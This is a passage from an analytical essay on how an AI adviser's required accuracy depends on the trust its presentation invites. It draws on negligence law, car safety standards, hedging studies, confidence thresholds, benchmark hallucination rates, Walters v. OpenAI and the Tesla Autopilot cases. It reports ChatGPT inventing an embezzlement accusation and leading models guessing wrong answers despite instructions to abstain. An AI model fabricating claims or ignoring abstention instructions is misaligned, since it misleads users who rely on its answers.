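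CORA was also wrong less often when physicians saw support for its answer, on about 7% of those questions compared with 34% of the others. Multiplying these error rates by the acceptance rates gives a harm of 0.046*L* per supported answer and 0.027*L* per unsupported one. The supported answers may therefore have done more harm per answer despite being more accurate, although this comparison is based on only 17 misled decisions.

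### When better answers mean less checking

The formula treats *e* and *a* as if a company could change one without affecting the other. But if people check less as a system improves, *e* falls while *a* rises, and the harm may hardly change.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out an extreme case in which someone checks a document drafted by an AI. A mistake takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but causes 600 minutes of trouble if it gets through. Finding it therefore saves 590 minutes. Each minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding a mistake that is still there, so it saves about 118 minutes multiplied by the chance that one remains. A sensible reader stops when another minute of checking would save no more than a minute, which happens when the chance of a remaining mistake falls to one in 118, or 0.85%.

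That stopping point doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. If 10% of its drafts contain a mistake, the reader checks each draft for about twelve minutes, and 0.85% of drafts still go out with a mistake. If only 2% contain a mistake, she checks each for about four minutes, and 0.85% still go out with one. She now accepts 42% of the drafts with mistakes instead of 8.5%, which cancels the improvement. A better AI saves her time but doesn't reduce the mistakes that get through until its error rate drops below 0.85%. She then stops checking, and any further improvement reduces them directly. Making mistakes quicker to find would reduce the number that get through even before that point, because she would have more reason to keep checking.

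In this model, invited trust is the reader's belief about the AI's error rate. If a company leads her to think that the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes as it does, she stops checking too soon. As long as the true error rate is above 8.5%, ten times as many mistakes get through. She appears to save about 12 minutes per document, but the total time rises by about 33 minutes when it includes dealing with the extra mistakes. Believing that the AI makes ten times as many mistakes as it does adds only about 7 minutes. In this example, a company unsure of its product's accuracy would do better to understate it.

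Lijo tested the prediction about misplaced trust on AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. But the prompt gave figures for the cost of checking and of missing an error, which people seldom have. The cancellation is also exact only if mistakes stay equally hard to find as the search goes on. Otherwise, the share that gets through changes somewhat with the AI's accuracy. The finding that misplaced trust never reduces the errors that get through is more robust.

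The experiments on conversation suggest that people do respond to accuracy, but less neatly. In the first experiment, where students got feedback, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 96% of those who heard it argue for a false answer on the last question, and the adviser that had been right half the time persuaded 71%. Acceptance was therefore about a third higher for the perfect adviser. If a developer halved its AI's errors and acceptance rose by the same proportion, the harm would fall by about a third instead of a half. The size of the effect is a guess, because only 45 students heard false arguments from these two advisers, and all of them had been unsure of the answer.

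People who get no feedback probably wouldn't notice that a chatbot had improved, so harm would fall in proportion to its errors. But if the company advertised the improvement, users might check less, which would undo some of that benefit.

### When the average hides the danger

Multiplying three averages works only if errors are no more common on the most dangerous questions than on others. Suppose the clinic's adviser answers 1,000 questions, 50 of them about combining drugs. A wrong answer costs £10,000 on those questions and £100 on the rest, and patients accept every answer. If 60 errors are spread evenly, three fall on the drug questions and the total harm is £35,700. If 30 of the 60 fall on the drug questions, the harm is £303,000, although the adviser is still right 94% of the time. The clinic therefore needs a separate error limit for drug questions, which it could meet partly by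 having the adviser decline the ones it is likely to get wrong.

Acceptance can cluster in the same way, because people catch fewer errors on subjects they know little about. If patients know least about drug interactions, *a* will be highest where *L* is also high.

One fault can also affect many people. A pharmacist who misremembers a drug interaction misleads her own customers, and a colleague may notice. A general assistant with the same fault could give the same wrong answer to a million people before anyone reports it. The expected harm per answer may be no greater than the pharmacist's, so a limit on expected harm per answer doesn't capture the difference. A limit on total harm would, because the permitted error rate would fall as the number of users rose. But a patient with one question runs the same risk however many other people ask it, and she may not see why a chatbot with fewer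 users should be allowed more errors.

### The Learned Hand formula

A famous American rule for negligence uses much the same factors. In January 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. The barge sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, whose job was to look after it, had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak.

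In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for an accident. He wrote that the duty to take a precaution depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the injury (*L*) and the burden of the precaution (*B*), and that omitting the precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. He added that the risk varies with time and place and is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour. Because it was wartime and tugs were constantly moving barges, he held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

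For an AI adviser, *P* is roughly *e* × *a*, since a mistake has to occur and the user has to miss it. Suppose the clinic can cut its errors from 6% to 1%, and each accepted error does £1,000 of harm. At the acceptance rates from CORA, the improvement prevents £4 of harm per answer if patients accept 8% of wrong answers, and £32.60 if they accept 65.2%. If the improvement costs £10 per answer, Hand's formula requires it only in the second case. At £2 the formula would require it in both cases, and at £50 in neither. The accuracy the clinic owes therefore depends on the cost of the next improvement as well as on trust. A general assistant will often owe more on this test, because its developer can spread the cost of one improvement over far more answers.

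The ceiling *H* doesn't depend on the cost of meeting it. Jaeger describes a similar view in English law in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025). In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew about a hundred yards out of a ground and hit a woman on the road. The House of Lords found the risk too small to make the club negligent. Lord Reid thought judges should consider how likely and how serious an injury was, but not how hard it would have been to prevent. In his view, the club shouldn't play there if it couldn't do so without creating a substantial risk. By the same reasoning, a clinic that can't get its adviser's errors on drug interactions below the ceiling, however much it spends, should stop answering those questions, whereas under Hand's formula it might be allowed to continue.

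Jaeger gave 1,046 people short negligence cases that stated the burden of precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss in plain language. Participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution cost less than the expected harm, as Hand's formula implies. But they also judged defendants more harshly as the risk rose, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost, and the probability of harm had a particularly strong effect. Ordinary people seem to combine Hand's balancing with something like a ceiling on acceptable risk. None of the cases was about AI, but a company that persuades users not to check its AI's answers raises the probability of harm, so ordinary people might judge it severely even if better accuracy would have been expensive.

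Juries rarely hear the formula, and the evidence seldom supplies figures for it. Its usual version also adds up everyone's costs and benefits, which Atiq considers a mistake in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (2026). In the 1970s, Ford defended leaving an $11 safety feature off the Pinto, a car that could explode in a crash, by arguing that the feature would cost $137 million in total and prevent only $49.5 million of harm. The jury still found Ford negligent. Atiq argues that courts should first compare the heaviest burden the precaution would place on any one person with the greatest expected loss any one person would face without it, and look at the totals afterwards. In the Pinto case, the burden was an extra $11 for a car buyer, which is trivial beside the risk of burning to death.

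The same objection applies to the break-even calculation. If a safer assistant kept a few people out of hospital but took three seconds longer to answer, the time lost across a hundred million users might outweigh the benefit to those few. On Atiq's approach, a court would start by comparing one user's three seconds with one patient's risk, and the assistant should probably take the extra time.

### Safety ratings for cars

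Car engineers explicitly account for the user's ability to catch a failure. ISO 26262, an international standard for electronic systems in cars, grades each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm, which the standard calls controllability. Each hazard is rated from A to D, with D the strictest, or needs only ordinary quality management if the risk is small. For the most severe injuries in the most common situations, the rating is B if the failure is simple to control, C if it is normally controllable, and D if it is difficult or impossible to control. A potentially fatal failure can still get a low rating if the situation where it could cause harm is rare enough.

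Controllability is roughly the opposite of the acceptance rate. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* defines "normally controllable" as meaning that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm. The physicians resisted CORA's unsupported errors 92% of the time, so those errors would count as normally controllable by that standard, while the errors with apparent support would fall in the worst class.

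The standard's ratings determine how rigorously engineers must guard against a failure but don't set an error rate. Engineers also have to judge what drivers will do. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied the standard to technology that steers a car to keep it in its lane. For cars that automate steering and speed but still need the driver to watch the road, they rated each hazard once for an attentive driver and once for a distracted one. Four of the five hazards, including a sudden loss of the steering function, went from B to D when the driver was distracted.

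The owner's manual told drivers to pay attention, but Becker and colleagues didn't assume they would. They cited reports of drivers misusing such systems, and studies suggesting that a distracted driver might take about ten seconds to look back at the road. They treated inattention as foreseeable misuse and applied the stricter rating unless the design kept drivers attentive. Under this approach, a company that expects visitors to believe its text box would have to plan for that belief even if it never meant to encourage it. The comparison is less exact for cars without a steering wheel, since the researchers found no clear guidance on judging controllability in highly automated cars and assumed the worst. ISO had a new version of the standard in draft in March 2026.

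The fifth hazard, in which the system steers too far and the car leaves its lane, got a D even with an attentive driver. Some wrong answers are also hard for an attentive user to catch. If a patient can't tell that a reassuring answer about two drugs is false, and nothing prompts her to ask a pharmacist, she is likely to accept it from the text box as readily as from the clinic. The text box's error rate on that question then has to be as low as the clinic's.

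## When hedges and disclaimers reduce the duty

If the company behind the text box can't make its answers about drugs as accurate as the clinic's, it could try to make people trust those answers less. Under the scaling claim, withdrawing an invitation to trust should remove the extra duty the invitation created, but not the minimum duty every company owes.

### What it takes to withdraw an invitation

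A company can add a disclaimer, a general warning that any of its AI's answers may be wrong. It can also train the model to hedge, which means expressing doubt about a particular statement, or to give the probability that the statement is true. Or it can have the model refuse to answer, which leaves the user with no answer to rely on.

A warning withdraws an invitation to trust only if a reasonable user would notice and understand it. Few people notice a sentence in the terms of service. Even if they do, "may be inaccurate" is true both of a system that gets one answer in ten thousand wrong and of one that gets one in five wrong, so a user can't tell from the warning which kind she is using.

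For a warning to reduce an AI's duty of accuracy, the user must be able to act on it. "Check with your doctor" is little help to someone who has the pills in front of her and can't get an appointment for three weeks. The rest of the AI's presentation must also be consistent with the warning. Calling the AI "trusted" or giving her a detailed interpretation of her blood test would contradict it.

Heller's "without responsibility" disclaimer met these conditions because the other bank had asked for the reference on those terms. On Hawley's account of trust, a good hedge is also how a careful speaker avoids a commitment she can't meet.

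### General disclaimers

The evidence that disclaimers change what people do is weak. In the experiment with 2,610 people, warning labels did little to reduce the AI's influence, although they changed people's opinion of the AI, so people had evidently noticed and understood them. In the study by Jones and colleagues, many students abandoned correct answers despite a warning, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison, so we can't tell how many more would have done so without it.

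Chatbots have also largely stopped giving medical disclaimers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of medical answers that included a disclaimer fell by about eight percentage points a year from 2022, and that only 0.97% had one by 2025. Across all years and models, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, 12.6% of those about mental health, and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions, the lowest rate of the five categories.

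Models released since then may behave differently. The count also covers only warnings within the answers, and many companies post a permanent notice near the text box. If disclaimers do little, dropping them may have done little harm. But a company can hardly argue that its chatbot warned a patient about a drug interaction when 39 out of 40 such answers contained no warning.

### Hedging a particular claim

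Hedges on individual answers have more effect. In an early experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

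*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers containing each of dozens of phrases. Only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, 84% relied on an answer that used "most likely", the same as for "I am sure". A company whose model says "most likely" may therefore think it has expressed doubt when readers have taken the answer as nearly certain.

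Admitting uncertainty has the opposite problem, because it made nearly everyone reject the answer. That is sensible if the answer is a wild guess but wasteful if the model is right 70% of the time. People were also reacting to an opening phrase without the long explanation that usually follows. Four paragraphs of fluent argument after "I'm not sure" may restore much of the trust lost at the start.

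A stated probability avoids the vagueness. "About 70% likely" means the same to everyone in principle, and anyone with enough of the model's answers can check whether those given that probability were right about 70% of the time. But a patient may not know what to do with the number. "90% likely to be safe" sounds reassuring, though few people would knowingly take two pills with a one in ten chance of a dangerous reaction. The adviser would probably help her more by telling her to ring a pharmacist first.

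### The cost of hedging everything

A warning on every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check, though lawyers may prefer it because it is so easy to add. The model described at the start answers a hundred questions and makes six errors, all of them among twenty answers it is unsure of. A patient who needs ten minutes to check an answer can find every error in 200 minutes if the model hedges only those twenty, but needs 1,000 minutes if it hedges all hundred. She will probably stop checking long before then, since someone who has seen the same warning on ninety correct answers has good reason to ignore the next one.

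Hedging everything also makes people less likely to follow good advice, including correct warnings about drugs. A clinic can reduce this risk by pairing doubt with the safer instruction. "I'm not certain, so don't take these drugs together until a pharmacist has checked" expresses doubt without making the dangerous choice more attractive.

### When a model should answer at all

Sometimes it is better not to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple rule for deciding when. The paper argues that models make things up partly because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

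They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying this by (1 − *t*), which is positive, gives *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats "I don't know" exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper itself prints 2 for the middle case, which doesn't match its formula.)

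How a company presents its AI affects the penalty because it changes how many wrong answers users catch. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, and users accept every right answer. If they catch eight out of nine wrong answers, the average wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, so the penalty is 1 and *t* is 0.5. If a more persuasive presentation leads them to catch only six out of nine, the penalty rises to 3 and *t* to 0.75. If they catch none, the penalty is 9 and *t* is 0.9.

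Suppose a well-calibrated model receives 100 questions. It is 95% confident on 60 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on 10 and 30% on the last 10.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 90 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 80 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | 3 | 25 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents eight wrong answers but also 22 right ones. This lowers the total score if the penalty for a wrong answer is one point and raises it if the penalty is nine. The clinic can therefore meet a stricter duty with the same model, but its patients will get fewer answers.

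Trust doesn't always raise the confidence threshold *t*. If a presentation makes people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same proportion, their ratio, and therefore *t*, stays the same. In the CORA experiment, acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more. If a loss counts ten times as much as a gain, the break-even points worked out earlier translate into thresholds of 85% confidence without apparent support and 95% with it.

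Kalai and colleagues say the penalty for a mistake should ideally reflect the real harm it does, but they think this is impractical for a general test because the harm depends on the application and its users. A clinic knows its application and its users, so it is better placed to choose a threshold than the developer of a general assistant.

A clinic can't assume that its model will follow a confidence threshold correctly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports tests of Gemma 27B, one of Google's open models. Over 1,000 trials with no threshold specified, the model tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%, which would be right only if a wrong answer lost about 0.6 points for every point a right answer gained. When the researchers told it to use a particular threshold, its behavior changed, but its own confidence affected its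 decisions only about two-thirds as much as the threshold did, which made it somewhat too cautious. A clinic would have to test whether its own model behaves better.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, regularly publishes a measure of how much they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. Models answer short factual questions on subjects such as health, law and business, without searching the web. The researchers make the questions hard enough that only an expert should know the answers. The instructions tell the models to answer only if they are confident, and say that no answer is better than a wrong one.

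The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right, including those it declined. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

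A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, not that 59% of its answers were wrong. A model that gets 90 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten has a rate of 60%, although only six of its 96 answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 is a real example. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it the highest accuracy of any model, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so Fable must have got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

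The net score takes one point off for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Applying the larger penalties to the published figures gives roughly these scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.5% | 54 | 45 | 18 |
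| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Fable is clearly the best of these models if a wrong answer loses one point. With a three-point penalty the models are about level, and with a nine-point penalty the order reverses. A museum might reasonably choose Fable for its guide, while a clinic might choose Argon for questions about drugs. But nobody told the models about the larger penalties, and Fable might have declined more questions if someone had.

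The measure has other limits. The grading rules count a question as declined only if the model gives no answer, so a wrong answer prefaced with "I'm not sure" probably counts the same as a confident one. The test also forbids searching for sources, which many products can do before they answer. Patients' questions are usually easier than the ones in the test, so a clinic can't infer its own error rate from these results. The results do show that several of the most capable models often guess even when the instructions discourage it.

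Developers have mixed incentives to change this. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall ranking of models, and avoiding wrong guesses a weight of 5%. That is better than giving no credit for restraint, but a developer seeking a high rank may still gain more by having its model attempt an answer.

### A false accusation and repeated warnings

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court considered how far warnings can protect a company from liability. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced an invented summary that accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI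 for defamation.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), she found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that Riehl admitted he hadn't believed the accusation.

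Riehl's situation comes close to meeting all the conditions for a real withdrawal. He saw and understood the warnings, and he could check the summary against the complaint. A patient who asks the clinic's adviser about her pills may see one faint notice, has no document to check the answer against, and has a reason to believe it because it carries the clinic's name. The ruling therefore does little to help the clinic, and as a trial court's decision it doesn't bind other courts.

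Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* describes OpenAI's broader suggestion that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be factual assertions. The argument goes too far, because weather forecasts are also probabilistic, and this doesn't excuse a forecaster who carelessly misreads her instruments.

Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, reports that the warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. The firm argued that Walters couldn't prove even negligence, because OpenAI leads the industry in reducing false outputs and takes care to warn users about the rest. It is fair to count a warning as care if the warning works. Leading the industry is a weaker defence, because a whole industry can be careless. Learned Hand made that point in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when he held that tugs without working radios were unseaworthy even though few tug owners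 supplied them.

The warnings also never reached Walters, who wasn't using ChatGPT. They protected his reputation only because Riehl heeded them. If Riehl had believed the accusation and printed it, his readers would have seen it without ChatGPT's warnings.

### What a disclaimer cannot exclude

A disclaimer can go beyond lowering expectations and declare that the company isn't liable even if users rely on the answers and come to harm. Consumer law restricts such disclaimers. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that sells a service to consumers can't exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill. What the business says about the service also becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. If a clinic sold access to its adviser by promising that pharmacists check it every week, it couldn't take the promise back in the small print.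 These rules depend on a contract, so they may not help someone who uses a free text box. The EU's new directive on defective products also prevents companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to people they injure.

In Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025), the lawyers P. Sivakumar and Dillion Chua explain that under Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, a business can exclude liability for damage caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable. It also can't use fine print to deliver a service substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected. If a shop lets a chatbot speak for it and the chatbot promises a refund, they think a clause disowning the chatbot's promises would probably be unenforceable. The second rule comes close to the claim that an AI's duty of accuracy grows with the trust it invites, because the more a business leads its customers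 to expect, the less it can take away in its terms.

Sivakumar and Chua also rely on a Singapore ruling of September 2025 that sanctioned a lawyer for filing invented case citations without checking them. They infer that a business that lets its chatbot make unchecked statements is arguably negligent too. This goes rather far, because a lawyer can look up every case before filing, but a shop can't read each of its chatbot's replies before the customer does. The shop can, as Sivakumar and Chua recommend, test the chatbot beforehand and send disputes and safety questions to its staff. They think a court would consider such steps, as well as the disclaimer's wording, when deciding whether the disclaimer was reasonable.

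## How interface design can match trust to reliability

A warning has to undo trust that the rest of the page has already created. The scaling claim suggests that features that make people more likely to believe an answer should instead appear only where tests show that the answers are reliable enough.

How reliable a model's answers need to be depends on how much more often an interface feature leads users to accept wrong ones. The company therefore has to test, for each subject, how often the model is right and how users behave when they see the feature.

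### Citations and displayed reasoning

A designer can apply the rule to citations one answer at a time. Before showing a citation, the system would check that the passage supports the specific claim and isn't merely on the same topic. Karnatak and colleagues add that users should be able to see why the system chose a source, and to correct the system if the source doesn't fit.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers with citations, and ten are wrong. Users accept 65% of wrong answers and 77% of right ones when the answers have citations, but 8% and 34% when they don't. These are roughly the rates for the physicians who used CORA, with and without apparent support. If an automatic checker removes the citations from eight of the ten wrong answers and, by mistake, from 5% of the right ones, users will accept about two wrong answers instead of six or seven, and about 67 right answers instead of 69.

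Users who learn that the system checks its citations might stop opening them, but even if they accepted every wrong answer the checker missed, they would accept fewer than three in total. The real benefit may be smaller if the citations weren't the only reason the physicians accepted more answers. The checker also can't help if the source itself is wrong or out of date.

Displayed reasoning is harder to match to reliability, because a model can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises two sets of experiments. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that examples people could reason from improved their decisions. Scores for how much each feature of a case had influenced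 the AI gave people nothing to check, and led to the same indiscriminate acceptance.

Lumbroso, who writes mainly about AI agents that carry out tasks, proposes that an agent should record what would have changed each important choice, so that others can test its reasons. The clinic's adviser could similarly give a reason that a pharmacist can check, such as "These are safe together because neither affects clotting", rather than "I have weighed the evidence carefully". Lumbroso acknowledges that a model can invent a checkable reason too, but checking can expose it. The proposal rests on argument and a few illustrations, mostly from Lumbroso's own projects, so nobody yet knows how much it would help patients.

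### Titles, voices and memory

A persona or voice accompanies every answer, including the wrong ones, so the company has to decide subject by subject whether to use it. If a clinic presents its AI adviser as "Dr Ava", a character in a white coat, it implies expertise in all of medicine and would have to test the adviser across all of medicine to justify that. Even if the adviser were accurate enough to satisfy the design rule, the clinic shouldn't use the title, because it would be dishonest to call the adviser a doctor.

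A synthetic voice can read a guess in the same calm tone as a fact, and someone listening away from a screen can't glance at the source. The clinic could have the voice state any doubt before the answer and send the source to the patient's phone. It could also compare how often people accept the same wrong answers in speech and in text, and use the voice only for subjects on which the adviser is reliable enough.

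Memory can make an adviser both more accurate and more persuasive. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect future systems to recall a user's history and preferences over long periods. They argue that trust should rest on demonstrated competence and on outputs that people can test. An adviser that remembers a patient's blood thinner can warn her about a painkiller. If it asks about her dog, she may feel that it knows her, but that isn't evidence that it knows pharmacology. This standard for trust favours showing a memory when the answer depends on it and letting the patient correct it, for example by asking, "You told me in March that you take warfarin. Is that still right?"

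### Designs that help people catch errors

A company can also keep a persuasive feature and make errors easier to catch. One method is to ask users for their own answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

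The physicians who used CORA always answered before seeing its answer, but passages that seemed to support a wrong answer still misled them. They also didn't adopt many of CORA's correct answers, possibly because some had become attached to their own. The experiment had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first helped or hurt. Requiring a guess from a patient who has no idea whether two drugs are safe together would probably just waste time.

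Marking the doubtful parts of an answer takes less time. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti and colleagues had people research cars with an AI search tool that sometimes made mistakes. Colour-coding the answers by confidence helped people spot incorrect information and make better decisions, without changing most other measures. But the marks have to be in the right places. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 30 programmers who used AI-written code. Marking the code that a programmer would probably need to change made the work faster, but marking the code that the model had been least likely to generate gave no benefit.

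A system can also let users see where its answers conflict. The clinic could put each drug question to its model five times and send the patient to a pharmacist if the answers differ. Lumbroso cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers if they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. Repeating the question misses any error that the model makes every time, and it sends some patients to a pharmacist about answers that were right.

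Less obviously, feedback on past accuracy can also lead people to accept wrong advice. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, it helped students resist an adviser that had always been wrong, but it also made them more willing to give up a correct answer when a previously reliable adviser made its first mistake. The students had good reason to believe an adviser with a perfect record, and in ordinary use such an adviser would usually be right again. But publishing an accuracy score also raises trust, so the clinic should give a separate score for drug questions and not advertise its overall average.

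Some checks take users' time without catching errors. Lumbroso notes that several AI coding tools prompt users to approve commands without giving them a realistic way to judge the consequences. Making a patient tick a box to confirm that she has "reviewed this advice" would be no better.

### Tesla's "Autopilot"

Carmakers faced the problem of matching trust to reliability before chatbot makers did. Tesla chose the name "Autopilot" for software that steers a car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. He was pressing the accelerator, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

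In the pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote that the federal road safety regulator had concluded that the name "Autopilot" may lead drivers to overestimate the system and "invites drivers to overly trust the automation". The regulator noted that other carmakers generally used more modest words such as "assist".

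The evidence that the name misled drivers was weaker than this suggests. The victims' expert had no data showing that the name confused people. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. McGee knew that he was responsible for driving and that the car wouldn't stop for stop signs. But he thought it would stop for a parked car, and said he had probably watched videos of people driving a Tesla with their hands off the wheel. He seems to have trusted the car too much on one point, which a general survey question about self-driving wouldn't detect.

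The design of the car gave McGee little reason to change his mind. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for motorways and similar roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on the road where he crashed. In three months the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. The regulator described a mismatch between weak controls on drivers and a system that took over much of the driving.

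Bloom dismissed the claim for negligent misrepresentation because Benavides Leon and Angulo, who were standing by the road, had not relied on anything Tesla told them. The claims over the car's design and warnings went to a jury. According to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a defence-side law firm's account, Tesla's marketing mattered at trial mainly as a possible ground for punitive damages. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla had to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict doesn't show how much of Tesla's responsibility the jury attributed to the name.

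Bloom upheld the award in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, which they think discourage innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business group, objects to a legal duty to add safety features that are not industry standard.

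According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, an administrative judge reviewed Tesla's marketing claims and surveys of people who had seen them. The judge found the name "Autopilot" ambiguous but misleading, because a reasonable person could think the system didn't need constant attention. The judge also found that "Full Self-Driving", the name Tesla used for a more advanced system, was "actually, unambiguously false". California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the findings in December 2025 and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days.

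According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla could avoid the suspension by confirming either that it had stopped using the name or that its cars could operate without a human actively monitoring them. This applies the design rule that a product should live up to its name or drop it. Tesla stopped using the name, and in February the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla would keep its licences. The other system is now called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

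Tesla still disputes the findings. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that the company sued on 13 February to have them reversed, and the suit appears to be undecided. Tesla also said that no customer had come forward to complain, but that is poor evidence, since a driver who trusts a car too much may not find out until it crashes.

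Buyers have had more difficulty than the regulator, which can act on what a company shows the public without proving what each buyer read. In autumn 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Tesla owners could not sue as a class over claims about self-driving. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* attributes the ruling to a lack of proof that all the owners had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The owners have asked the full court to reconsider.

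### Laws on what an AI may call itself

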